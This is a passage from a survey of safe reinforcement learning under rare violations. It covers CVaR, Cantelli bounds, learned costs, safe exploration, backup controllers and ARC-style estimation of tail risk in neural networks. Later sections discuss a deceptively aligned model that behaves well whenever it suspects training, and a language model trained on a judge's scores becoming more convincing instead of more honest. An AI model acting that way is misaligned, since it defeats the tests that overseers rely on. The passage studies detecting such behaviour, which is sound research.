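The main example is a maze with a short path and a long one. On the short path, a guard is present in 20% of episodes and demands a payment that averages 32 points, twice the reward for reaching the target. The long path is better for CVaR. But in one run of the standard method, the agent neither met a guard nor reached the target in up to 90% of episodes, so those episodes all had the same low return. Because the algorithm updated only on its worst episodes, it never learned from the ones in which the agent took the long path.

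Greenberg and colleagues' remedy starts with α = 1, which makes CVaR the ordinary average, and gradually lowers α to its target. It also uses the cross-entropy method to sample difficult conditions more often, such as episodes with an expensive guard. The agent then learned to take the long path. *Return Capping* (2025) points out that starting with the ordinary average can leave the policy stuck at the best solution for the average when that differs from the best for CVaR. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) adds a gradient for the quantiles of the return, which uses all the sampled episodes. When no violations occur, all the quantiles of a binary safety cost are zero, so neither approach adds information about it.

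With a graded margin, CVaR does provide new information. In the running example, the average position in the worst 1% of episodes is μ + 2.67σ. Its gradient with respect to μ is 1 at every z, and its gradient with respect to σ is 2.67, so the agent also learns to be more precise. For the two policies above, the average distance in the worst 1% of episodes is 2.3 for the precise one and −1.7 for the other. However, the gradient estimate is noisier than with the plain average, because only about ten of every 1,000 episodes contribute. The relative error of the gradient with respect to μ is about 0.47, compared with 0.045 for the plain average.

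Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, use the mean and variance of all episodes instead. Cantelli's inequality limits how much probability any distribution with a given mean and variance can have beyond a certain point. Applied to the distance in the running example, it gives

p ≤ 1/(1 + z²)

whatever the shape of the noise. The two policies get bounds of 3.8% and 20%, so the bound ranks them correctly. To use it during training, the algorithm needs the square of the total cost as a sum of contributions from single steps, so it includes the running total in the state. If the costs are 3 and then 4, the first step contributes 9 and the second contributes 16 + 2·3·4 = 40, which together make 49, the square of 7.

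The method was the most reliable at staying within its limit in all three environments that Tangri and Calliess tested. They claim it is stable only with dense costs, which vary from episode to episode even when no limit is broken. The bound is also very conservative. To guarantee a violation probability of 1% in the running example, the agent must keep z at about 10, although 2.33 would be enough. For a probability of one in a million, z must be about 1,000. Assuming Gaussian noise would allow a much smaller z, but Tangri and Calliess found that a Gaussian tail underestimated the risk in their experiments.

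### When the margin is wrong or missing

Because a margin replaces direct evidence of violations, an error in it can go unnoticed. Suppose the sensor in the running example places the edge at 6 when it is really at 5, and the agent uses that reading to keep its violation probability at the limit of one in a million. The agent stops 4.75 units short of where the sensor places the edge, but only 3.75 units short of the real edge. Its true violation probability is about 87 times the limit, yet only one in 12 batches of 1,000 episodes contains a violation. Recording violations alongside the margin would reveal this error slowly and a larger one sooner.

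The designer also has to know what to measure. Ma and colleagues reply that an agent without access to distances and speeds lacks the information to make safe decisions. Their argument is convincing for collisions, where sensors can usually measure both. For their navigation tests, Yu and colleagues estimated distance and speed from simulated sensors and used the values for the closest obstacle. But the argument doesn't help when people can recognise a violation afterwards but can't say how close other episodes came to one.

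In such cases, an algorithm can try to learn a graded measure from labels. Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, assume that a labeller marks each whole episode, or part of one, as safe or unsafe, without saying which step was at fault. Their method, TraCeS, trains a network to give each step a factor between 0 and 1, and the product of the factors is the predicted probability that the episode is safe. If the factors are 1, 0.9, 0.2 and 1, the predicted probability is 0.18, mostly because of the third step. A Lagrangian method then uses the logarithms of the factors as per-step costs.

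Low and Kumar tested TraCeS on 12 simulated control tasks in which an episode was unsafe if its total cost exceeded 25. A script provided the labels, and the algorithm had no access to the costs or the limit. The average cost of the final policies was below 25 in every task. In a hopping task it was 17, compared with 284 for a simpler model trained to learn the costs and the limit separately. The learned costs usually peaked around the step that made the episode unsafe, when the true total passed 25.

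TraCeS still needs examples of violations. If every label is safe, the network fits the data perfectly by setting all factors to 1, and it then predicts no danger anywhere. Low and Kumar first trained it to about 95% accuracy on an existing collection of safe and unsafe episodes. As the policy changed, they had more episodes labelled and mixed in old data to prevent forgetting. In eight of the tasks, the average number of these additional labelled episodes ranged from 2,700 to 5,800 per task. They required only 90% of episodes to be safe, so the experiments do not show how the method would perform when violations are very rare.

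Closeness to a violation is even harder to measure when the violation is deception by a language model, because there is no natural distance between an honest answer and a deceptive one. A judge model can give graded scores, as in Wang and colleagues' self-play system, but the scores reflect how harmful an answer looks to the judge. A false answer that convinces the judge gets the same score as an honest one, and training on that score could make the model more convincing instead of more honest. Learned step-by-step costs have the same weakness, because if the labeller marks a successful deception as safe, the network learns that the steps leading to it were harmless.

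## Learning about danger without causing it

Without a sensor that measures how close it is to violating a constraint, an agent can learn only from binary costs. If it must never violate the constraint, it cannot learn where the safety boundary is, however much data it collects.

### Two environments that look the same

Take the running example without noise, so that the agent ends up exactly where it aims. In environment A the edge is at 5, and in environment B it is at 50. After each episode the agent observes its position, its reward and a cost of 0 or 1. The argument has three premises:

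1. Up to position 5, the two environments return the same observations.
2. The agent's choices depend only on its past observations, its initial knowledge and its own random numbers.
3. In A, the agent never goes past 5.

Before the first episode, the agent has the same information in both environments, so it makes the same choice in both. That choice is at most 5, so the observation is also the same. The agent then makes the same second choice, and so on throughout training. So it never goes past 5 in B, and it gives up as much as 45 units of reward per episode there. Any agent that would explore past 5 in B falls over the edge in A.

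The same reasoning applies to positions other than 5. An episode at 0 without a violation does not rule out an edge at 0.1, so an agent that must be safe wherever the edge might be cannot leave its starting position.

Tolerating a small risk of a fall in A gives the agent only a small chance of discovering the free space in B. Suppose the agent chooses partly at random and has a 1% chance of going past 5 at some point during training in A. Its history is the same in both environments until then, so it also has a 1% chance of ever going past 5 in B. Reducing the risk of a fall in A reduces the chance of discovering the free space in B by the same amount.

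*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) calls the problem "hopeless" for an agent that can learn only by trying actions, since an untried action could be excellent or disastrous. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) similarly states that an agent learning online from a binary failure signal cannot avoid every failure. Both claims are about learning, since an agent could avoid all violations by staying at 0 forever, but it would learn nothing about the edge.

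A designer can avoid this conclusion only by removing one of the premises. A distance sensor removes the first. Most of the methods below instead give the agent more knowledge, so that it can rule out one of the two environments without visiting the place where they differ. The safety of each method depends on how reliable that knowledge is.

### Assuming that danger changes gradually

Safe Bayesian optimisation assumes that similar actions are similarly dangerous. The classic algorithm is SafeOpt (Sui and colleagues, 2015). According to *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021), such methods first explore and expand a safe set, and only then concentrate on performance.

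The agent starts from an action it knows to be safe and measures its safety value g, which must not fall below zero. It also needs a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how much g can change per unit of distance. Every action within a distance of g(x)/L from a measured action x must then be safe. The agent tries an action near the border of this region, measures g again and extends the region.

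Suppose g is the distance to the edge, the edge is at 5 and L is 2. At position 0 the agent measures 5, so it can conclude that everything up to 2.5 is safe. When it moves to 2.5, it measures 2.5, which extends the known safe region by 1.25, to 3.75. Each measurement halves the distance between the known safe region and the edge. After six measurements, that distance is less than 0.1, and the agent has not crossed the edge.

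The true slope of g is 1, so L = 2 was somewhat cautious. With L = 10, the agent would need 38 measurements to get as close. With L = 0.5, the agent would conclude from its first measurement that everything up to 10 is safe, and it could fall on its second attempt. Measurements at 0 and 1 would have revealed this error, because g drops by 1 between them. But if g falls gently up to 3 and steeply after that, no measurement below 3 can reveal the steep part. The method also cannot cross a dangerous region, so the agent will never reach a safe region beyond it, even if the reward there is higher.

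Smoothness helps much less when the agent observes only binary costs. The cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge, so it has no Lipschitz constant. With noise of σ = 1, the violation probability p still changes smoothly, by at most 0.4 per unit of position. After a thousand episodes without a violation, the agent can be 95% confident that p is below about 0.3%. If the limit is 1%, it may then move (1% − 0.3%)/0.4, or 0.0175 units. At that rate, moving one unit takes about 57 batches of a thousand episodes. If the limit is one in a million, six million violation-free episodes allow a step of about a millionth of a unit.

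### A critic trained where failures are cheap

A designer can also let the agent fail where failure is harmless, then apply what it learned to the real task. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) did this with SQRL, a two-phase method that uses a safety critic. In the first phase, the agent practises an easier task in an environment that tolerates failures, such as a simulator, and the critic learns to predict the discounted probability of a future failure after each action. The agent deliberately picks actions whose predicted risk is just below a threshold ε, because these teach the critic most about the boundary between safe and unsafe actions. In the second phase, the agent learns the real task and rejects any action whose predicted risk is above ε. If this rules out every sampled action, the agent takes the one with the lowest predicted risk.

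Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL on three simulated tasks. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent fell in about 1% of the time while learning. A four-legged robot that had practised running at 0.3 metres per second fell about 5% of the time while learning to run at 0.4, roughly a third as often as a robot without the critic. A robot hand that had to rotate a cube dropped it less often with SQRL than with any other method, but an agent without a critic became better at the task. They say the hand's safety policy may be too cautious.

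The threshold gives the designer some control over this trade-off. The navigation agent took a long detour around the lava with ε = 0.05 and used the bridge with ε = 0.2.

Their safety proof assumes that the critic is exactly right and that the first phase covered every state and action the agent meets in the second. It also assumes that every transition into a failure has a probability of either zero or more than ε. With ε = 0.05, the proof does not cover rare failures, such as an action that fails once in a hundred attempts.

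The coverage assumption connects the two environments. Suppose the critic learned about an edge at 5 and keeps the agent 1 unit away, at position 4. If the real edge is at 3.5, the agent falls in every episode. If the real edge is at 50, the agent stays at 4 and observes nothing there that would show the critic is wrong. Ju and colleagues' 2026 critic for a four-legged robot avoids some of this mismatch by learning from that robot's own simulated falls, but this requires the robot to fall in simulation.

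### Treating the unfamiliar as dangerous

Bharadhwaj and colleagues assumed no practice environment, so their safety critic learns during the task itself. It is trained to overestimate the danger of unfamiliar actions. Its training objective adds two terms to the usual prediction error. One raises the predicted danger of actions the current policy would choose, and the other lowers the predicted danger of actions in the stored data. The two terms cancel where the policy behaves as it did in the past, but the predicted danger rises where the policy favours an action that is rare in the data.

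Before each step, the agent samples up to 100 actions from its policy and looks for one whose predicted danger is at most

ε = (1 − γ)·(χ − failure rate in the previous epoch)

where χ is the permitted failure rate and γ the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, χ = 3% and a recent failure rate of 1%, ε is 0.0002. If recent failures exceed 3%, ε is negative, no action passes, and the agent takes the one with the lowest predicted danger.

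Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, including a robot arm that pushes a block without toppling it and a four-legged robot that must not fall. Failure rates were up to 50% lower than with earlier methods, while task performance was similar or better.

Despite this pessimism, there were "quite a few failures" early in training even with χ = 0, because a neural network that has seen little data can also underestimate danger. Failures fell, on average, below the chosen threshold after about 500 episodes. Stricter thresholds reduced failures but also slowed learning of the task.

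The theory allows for failures too. If χ shrinks over time at the right rate, the total number of failures after T steps grows no faster than √T. The failure rate then tends to zero, but the total can keep growing, and quadrupling the number of steps may double it.

This method assumes that unfamiliar actions are the dangerous ones. When that assumption is wrong, the error tends to persist. In environment B, a critic that predicts danger beyond 5 keeps the agent from going there, so the agent never collects the safe episodes that would correct the prediction. A less pessimistic critic would let the agent explore, but in environment A that agent would fall.

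### Violations inside a learned model

People can avoid driving into a wall without ever having hit one because they can predict what would happen. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) gives an agent a similar ability. The agent learns a model of how its actions change the state and practises inside that model, where violations harm nobody. The engineer has to specify which states count as violations, but the agent works out which other states are irrecoverable, meaning they lead to a violation whatever it does next.

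The main assumption is that a violation follows within H steps of entering an irrecoverable state, so the agent needs to look only H steps ahead. Once an imagined episode reaches a violation, it stays there and loses C at every later step. Thomas and colleagues calculated how large C must be for every unsafe action to be worth less than every safe one:

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

where r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest rewards per step. The worst case is an unsafe action that earns the highest reward for H steps before the violation, compared with a safe one that earns the lowest reward for ever. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed 0.11 if H is 10, 1.7 if H is 100 and 151 if H is 500. A longer delay needs a larger penalty because discounting shrinks its effect.

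These penalties work only if the model is accurate. For their guarantee, Thomas and colleagues assume that the model predicts a set of possible next states that always includes the true one, and that the agent plans for the worst state in the set. Far from the agent's past experience, the set must be large to reliably include the true next state. The worst case may then look so bad for every action that the guarantee no longer identifies a safe one.

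In practice, they trained several neural networks and averaged over their predictions, because planning for the worst prediction was "overly conservative and harmed exploration". The guarantee therefore does not cover the version they tested, which looked 10 steps ahead on four simulated walking robots. Its returns were similar to or better than those of methods without a model, with a fraction of the violations. It still committed some violations, and it collected its first data with a random policy, which offers no protection.

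A learned model also does not define what counts as a violation. In the running example, the agent already knows how its aim affects its position, but not where the edge is. A model helps when the engineer can describe the forbidden states but not the actions that lead to them.

### Partly known dynamics and backup controllers

Control engineers often know enough about a machine to rule out many environments from the start. Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024), in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, asked how little knowledge is enough for zero violations. In their setting, the agent knows the boundary of the safe region, and its state moves according to

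velocity = drift + g·control

The drift, such as a current or a slope, is unknown. Ray and colleagues prove that an agent at the boundary cannot guarantee safety from a single snapshot of its state, even if it knows g exactly. For any control the agent picks, some drift would carry it over the boundary.

A brief history is enough, however, if the agent also knows the direction in which its controls act and a range for their strength. Suppose a vehicle applies a control of 1 and moves towards a wall at a measured speed of 3, and each unit of control adds g to that speed, where g is between 1 and 2. Reducing the control by 3.5 lowers the speed by between 3.5 and 7, so the vehicle will move away from the wall at a speed of at least 0.5. This calculation doesn't require the drift, because the measured speed already includes it. If the sign of g were unknown, the same correction could push the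 vehicle into the wall.

This result holds only if the controls can directly change every component of the state. That rules out a car whose state consists of position and speed, since the pedals affect position only through speed. The correction can also require more force than a real motor can supply. In that case, Ray and colleagues suggest intervening further from the boundary, which gives up some of the safe region.

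Another option is to design a backup controller from a model of the machine and let it take over near the boundary. This prevents violations, but it can also remove the training signal. When the backup replaces the agent's action, the outcome no longer depends on what the agent proposed, so the gradient for that step is zero and the agent learns little about how to avoid the next intervention.

In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) address this problem with a system called AutoSafe, which blends the two actions instead of switching between them:

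executed action = (1 − λ)·learner's action + λ·backup action

Here λ is a blending weight, not a Lagrange multiplier. It is 0 well inside the safe region and rises to 1 at the boundary. The agent learns a second parameter that sets how sharply λ rises. At one setting, λ is 0.08 halfway to the boundary and 0.36 with a fifth of the margin left. With a fifth left, the learner still receives 64% of its usual gradient, and its random exploration also shrinks to 64% of its usual size.

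The table gives the average number of violations over five runs.

| Method | Cart-pole | Blood glucose | Drone | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 74 | 24 | 2,437 | 1,896 |
| Lagrangian | 99 | 24 | 262,756 | 17,825 |
| Backup, abrupt switching | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0.2 |
| AutoSafe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The drone's average return was 741 with AutoSafe and 17.5 with abrupt switching. In the glucose task, the return was slightly higher with abrupt switching. Cao and colleagues also trained a real cart-pole system, which learned to balance a pole while AutoSafe kept the system within its limits.

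Most of this safety comes from the engineers' model, which the Lagrangian method did not have. The comparison with abrupt switching is fairer, because both methods use the same type of backup. A certified backup should keep the drone safe from anywhere inside its certified region, so the 50 violations under abrupt switching suggest that the certificate did not hold exactly in that task. AutoSafe had no violations, which is a good experimental result but does not prove that they cannot occur.

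A cautious backup also reduces performance when it conflicts with the task. Cao and colleagues used a backup that always steered the cart to the centre of its track, while the learner had to balance the pole 0.1 or 0.2 metres away. With abrupt switching, the rate of interventions stopped falling after about 20,000 steps, and learning stalled. AutoSafe learned to rely less on the backup and reached the targets more reliably. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that an inaccurate or overly conservative model can still limit what the agent explores and achieves.

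### Asking for help

Even when nobody can write down a model, someone may know what to do. Plaut and colleagues study an agent that can ask a mentor at any step and see what action the mentor would take. Unlike the human who blocked dangerous moves in Atari games, the mentor does not watch for mistakes, so the agent must recognise when it needs help.

At each step, every action has some probability of avoiding a catastrophe. The agent's chance of surviving the whole run is the product of these probabilities for the actions it takes, but it never observes them. Its regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor a question to approach zero as the run gets longer.

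Under the assumption of local generalisation, a form of smoothness, using the mentor's action from one situation in another lowers the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

Even so, their first theorem shows that any agent that asks the mentor on a vanishing share of steps can face an environment in which its regret approaches 1, so it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. At least 90% of the sections never get a question, and in those the agent can only guess. Each wrong guess has an average 0.0025% chance of causing a catastrophe, but the agent makes about 450,000 of them, so its chance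 of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000.

The positive theorem also assumes that the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary online learning, where mistakes are not catastrophic. One example is the class of policies that take one action below a single cut-off and another above it, provided the adversary cannot choose situations too precisely. The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those whose actions differ from the mentor's. It queries the mentor occasionally at random, which keeps mistakes few, and whenever the proposed action is unfamiliar, which keeps each mistake small. An action is unfamiliar if the mentor has not chosen it in any sufficiently similar situation.

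Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. For a million steps and n = 1, that gives a regret of 0.01 and questions on 10% of steps. For n = 10, the regret is 0.52, and the agent asks on 72% of steps. With many dimensions, the agent therefore has to ask much more often, and the guarantee on regret is much weaker.

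The agent also inherits the mentor's errors, since the theorem guarantees only that the agent will be nearly as safe as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues show that without local generalisation or a substitute, success can be impossible even for a learnable class of policies. In 2024 they left open whether a similar guarantee holds for reinforcement learning with irreversible actions, where the agent must also earn a high reward in its single attempt.

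### How many violations are enough

Some designers can accept a limited number of violations. Castellano and colleagues calculated how much exposure to danger an agent needs when it has no model and no mentor. In their simplest case, there are K machines, M of which sometimes cause damage. The agent tries machines at random and permanently discards any that causes damage, so it never discards a safe machine and commits exactly one violation for each unsafe machine it finds.

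The agent may use an unsafe machine many times before it causes damage. If a machine causes damage with probability μ on each use, the first damage takes 1/μ uses on average. Suppose three of ten machines are unsafe, with damage probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.001. The agent will use unsafe machines 2 + 10 + 1,000 = 1,012 times on average, but only three of those uses will cause damage. Castellano and colleagues' bound on the expected time to find all three is about 12,700 rounds. Nearly all of this time is spent finding the machine with a damage probability of 0.001.

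Learning to stay within a damage budget takes more violations than learning to avoid damage entirely. If the designer permits damage in up to 1% of uses, a single failure no longer proves that a machine is unsafe. The agent instead runs a statistical test that compares two hypotheses after each use and stops when the evidence against the machine is strong enough. The bound is about 1,540 uses per unsafe machine if the test must separate machines with failure rates above 1% from those at or below 0.5%, with at most a 5% chance of discarding a good one. A machine just above the limit would cause about 15 failures in that many uses. The test guarantees nothing about machines with rates between 0.5% and 1%.

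For problems with many steps, Castellano and colleagues use a table with an entry for every combination of state and action. Each entry starts as safe. The algorithm marks it as unsafe if the action causes damage or leads to a state in which every action is already marked. The second condition lets the algorithm identify irrecoverable states without causing more damage. Since the algorithm never tries a marked combination again, it causes damage at most once for each combination that can do so directly. With 400 combinations, transition probabilities of at least 0.1 and a delay of up to five steps before damage appears, the expected number of trials is at most about 144,000. This analysis assumes that the algorithm can test any combination at will, which is easy in a simulator but usually impossible for a robot.

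An agent that uses a table learns about each action separately, so it can need many violations. In the running example without noise, suppose the agent chooses among positions 0.1 apart, from 0 to 50, and the edge is at 5. With a table, it would have to fall 450 times to mark every unsafe position. An agent that can infer from one fall that every position farther out is also unsafe needs only one. It moves outwards in steps of 0.1 and falls on its 51st attempt, at 5.1. Repeatedly halving the interval that contains the edge would locate it to within 0.1 in only nine attempts, but five of them would end in a fall.

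## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a sample

In the running example, the edge belongs to the environment, so the agent has to cross it, sense it or learn about it from someone else. The developer of a language model, by contrast, has all the network's weights, and if a second network judges which answers are violations, the developer has those weights too. The two networks form one calculation that turns a prompt into a 0 or a 1. This calculation and the distribution of prompts determine the violation probability, just as z determines p in the running example for anyone who knows b. A developer who could calculate this probability, even roughly, could use gradient descent to reduce the estimate without having seen a violation.

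### What a search for failures misses

The main proposal of this kind is the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024). Its example is an engineering assistant, a network M that reads a project description x and suggests an action M(x). Another network, the catastrophe detector C, outputs 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm and 0 otherwise. Developers can use C during training, but running it on every action after release would cost too much. They want to know the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 when x is drawn from a given input distribution. Such a catastrophe must never happen, so the threshold is d = 0.

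The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers train the model on failing inputs found by a red team, so each improvement depends on finding a failure first. Users may try inputs that the red team didn't think of, and attackers may search for longer than it did. Even without attackers, a model usually handles far more inputs after release than before. If it fails once in 100 million inputs, a red team that tries a million has a 1% chance of finding a failure, while a billion uses after release would produce about ten failures.

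A system may also hide its failures deliberately. The Alignment Research Center considers a deceptively aligned system, which has harmful aims but behaves well whenever it suspects that it is in training. Adversarial training might never catch it. But even a system very good at recognising tests will occasionally mistake one for real use and act harmfully, perhaps once in a trillion inputs. A harmless system would almost never take a complicated catastrophic action by accident. The probability of such an action should therefore differ between the two systems by many orders of magnitude, so a rough estimate would be enough to tell them apart.

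Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that a developer could also train the model to lower the estimate, if the estimate is a differentiable function of the weights. With importance sampling, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training, because the sampler has to find failing inputs before it can reweight them. An estimate computed from the network's internal workings doesn't require finding failing inputs first.

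### Passing a distribution through the network

Each layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers, its activations, into the next. If the inputs vary at random, so do the activations. The Alignment Research Center proposes to describe the distribution of activations at each layer and calculate the next layer's distribution from it, until the calculation reaches the output of C. The simplest version describes every layer by a Gaussian, with a mean for each activation and a covariance for each pair. Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, gives the formulas:

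1. Start with the mean vector m and the covariance matrix V of the inputs.
2. Where a layer multiplies its input by a matrix A and adds a vector c, replace m with Am + c and V with AVAᵀ. This step is exact.
3. Where a layer sets negative activations to zero (an operation called ReLU), calculate the new means and covariances and treat the result as Gaussian again. An activation with mean m and standard deviation s gets the new mean m·Φ(m/s) + s·φ(m/s), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and φ is its density.
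4. At the last layer, read off the probability that the output is on the side that C counts as a catastrophe.

Step 3 is an approximation because the output of a ReLU is not Gaussian. Among all Gaussians, the one with the matching mean and covariance has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution, but it can still be very inaccurate in the tail. Suppose a standard normal input passes through a single ReLU and a violation is an output above 4. The true probability of a violation is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. The ReLU's output has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.58, and a Gaussian with those values exceeds 4 with probability 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, about 90,000 times too low.

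For training, however, the direction of the gradient matters more than the size of the estimate. Raising the mean of the input slightly raises both the true probability and the estimate, so an update that lowers one also lowers the other. Most batches of 1,000 samples would have given no direction.

Other descriptions may suit rare events better. In one example from the Alignment Research Center, C flags an action only if it is extreme in 20 directions at once. Suppose an analysis of M finds the feature that drives each direction, and each feature is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰. This is easy to calculate, but nobody could estimate a probability that small by sampling.

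This estimate depends on the features being independent. If a condition that occurs once in a million inputs switches on all 20 features together, the true probability is at least 10⁻⁶, which is 34 orders of magnitude higher than the estimate. A deceptive model that acts on a single decision would probably be such a case, so the estimator is useful against it only if it finds the common cause.

Finding the right features poses a problem much like the vanishing gradient. Sparse autoencoders, a standard tool for extracting features from a network, learn from sampled activations, which would contain no catastrophes. The Alignment Research Center describes a variant that computes its training loss from the previous layer's distribution instead of from samples, but this loss is still an average over all inputs. A feature that represents lethality might be decisive for the probability of a catastrophe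 but almost useless for describing typical inputs, so learning it would reduce the loss very little. The Center lists finding a better loss function as an open problem.

It also calls the layer-by-layer approach fundamentally flawed, for two reasons. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function h(x), and the next computes h(x) again and checks that the two results agree, which they always do. A description of the first layer's activations would treat h(x) as a coin flip unrelated to x, so the estimated probability of agreement would be 50% instead of 100%. Describing all the layers jointly would fix this but create another problem. If the description includes combinations of activations that no input can produce, a network that checks its own consistency can make the estimate arbitrarily wrong. If it excludes them, the estimate is nonzero only when the description already includes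 a failing input, and finding such an input is the original problem.

The practical record in 2024 was modest. The Center acknowledged that none of its experiments had yet beaten methods based on importance sampling.

### A contest on small transformers

Wu and Hilton published the first systematic comparison of estimation methods. They used three transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with one, two and four layers. They tested eight kinds of input, each made of randomly drawn tokens, such as English words or fragments of Python code. The event was a particular token getting the highest logit, the raw score that decides which token the model outputs. For each kind of input, they ran about 4.3 billion samples to measure the true probabilities and picked up to 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method then had a budget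 of about 65,000 runs, in which the event would almost never occur under ordinary sampling.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. One changes the probabilities of the tokens at each position separately, favouring those that raise the target's logit. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, replacing one token at a time using a search technique from a program that finds jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training).

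Two other methods extrapolate from activations. The simpler one fits a Gaussian to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. The other, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), records the final activations for 65,536 inputs and splits each record into two parts, one along a direction that leads to the target token and one containing everything else. It then combines every first part with every second part to make 4.3 billion synthetic records, and its estimate is the share of these that would produce the target. QLD works if the two parts are independent and contribute about equally to producing the target, but recombining adds nothing if only one part matters.

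Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

which is zero for a perfect estimate, 6.7 for one that is ten times too low and 1.4 for one that is ten times too high. The table gives the average losses.

| Layers | Best constant guess | Gaussian fit | QLD | Importance sampling, separate tokens | Importance sampling, whole inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
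| 1 | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performed best at every size. Wu and Hilton also report squared errors in the logarithm, which are easier to interpret. In the four-layer model, the best method was typically off by a factor of about 5, QLD by a factor of 9 and a constant guess by a factor of 14. Giving QLD far more samples improved its accuracy, but it levelled off below that of the sampling methods, so QLD's independence assumption was the main limit.

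They argue that the other family is still worth pursuing because importance sampling has to find a failing input. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. The hash is designed so that nobody can find an input that produces a given output, but anyone can estimate that output's probability by treating the outputs as random. It is unknown whether dangerous behaviour in real models is hidden in a similar way. The experiment doesn't address this because it covers only single output tokens, which are much simpler than harmful plans and which a developer could filter out.

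### Splitting a rare event into common steps

The importance-sampling methods often found no failing input for the rarest tokens, so their estimates were exactly zero and the loss was infinite. Wu and Hilton dealt with this by fitting a correction to each method's outputs before scoring them. The fit used the true probabilities of other tokens, which a developer would not have in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, removed the correction and replaced the loss with

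loss = ∫ (t − p)·(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = q

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets how much more the loss penalizes underestimates than overestimates. With α = 2 and ε = 0, this is Wu and Hilton's loss. With α = 1.5, overestimating and underestimating by the same factor are penalized almost equally. For any α, the loss is lowest when q = p, so it gives no incentive to distort an estimate.

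They also tested a new estimator on the same benchmark, based on adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. In the running example with the edge at 4, the method would start with 1,000 random positions and keep the highest 10%, which lie above about 1.28. It would copy these until there were 1,000 again, then move each copy at random without letting it drop below 1.28. Repeating these steps would raise the threshold to about 2.33, then 3.09, then 3.72, and 32% of the positions above 3.72 would be past the edge. Multiplying the shares gives the correct probability, 0.1⁴ × 0.32 = 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

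Parulekar and Liu apply this method to the final activations of the language model instead of to its input text. The score is the target's logit minus the highest other logit, and it rises from round to round. The random moves follow a heavy-tailed distribution fitted to ordinary activations, so the method can reach the target region even when no search over text succeeds. But the result is only as accurate as the fitted distribution, and the activations the method reaches need not correspond to any real text.

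With α = 1.5, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With α = 2, QLD did better. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest events, but this loss penalizes overestimates only lightly. The new method's estimates were less biased but more scattered, with some severe underestimates on strings of hexadecimal characters, where the fitted distribution had the wrong tails.

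When a designer uses the estimate to enforce a safety limit, underestimating the failure rate is worse than overestimating it. If the limit is one in a million, an estimate ten times too high makes the policy more cautious than necessary, while one ten times too low lets the failure rate reach ten times the limit. The larger α is therefore the better choice for a safety constraint, and on this benchmark so is a method with a known upward bias.

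### Using an estimate as a training target

All these tests measured fixed models, so they don't show whether training a model to lower an estimate improves its behaviour. Wu tested something close to this in his thesis. A classifier's answer to an input is either right or wrong, so a tiny change in the weights almost never changes its accuracy on a sample. The gradient of the sampled accuracy is therefore zero, even though the true accuracy does change with the weights. Developers usually get around this by training on cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. Cross-entropy is smooth, but minimising it is not quite the same as maximising accuracy.

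Wu trained recurrent networks with fewer than 100 parameters each to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. His method estimates accuracy without sampling by tracking a mixture of Gaussians through the network. Each ReLU splits every Gaussian into two, one for inputs that turn the neuron on and one for inputs that turn it off. The number of Gaussians would double with every neuron, so the method keeps only the 10,000 with the highest probability.

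For lists of three numbers, Wu could calculate the accuracy exactly. One network had stopped improving under cross-entropy at 83.8%. Training it on this exact value raised its accuracy by 1.58 percentage points to 85.4%, while the best loss based on sampling added 0.93 points. For longer lists he had to use the approximate method, which usually beat cross-entropy as well. But it usually did worse than a sampling-based loss that replaces the jump between right and wrong with a steep but smooth curve.

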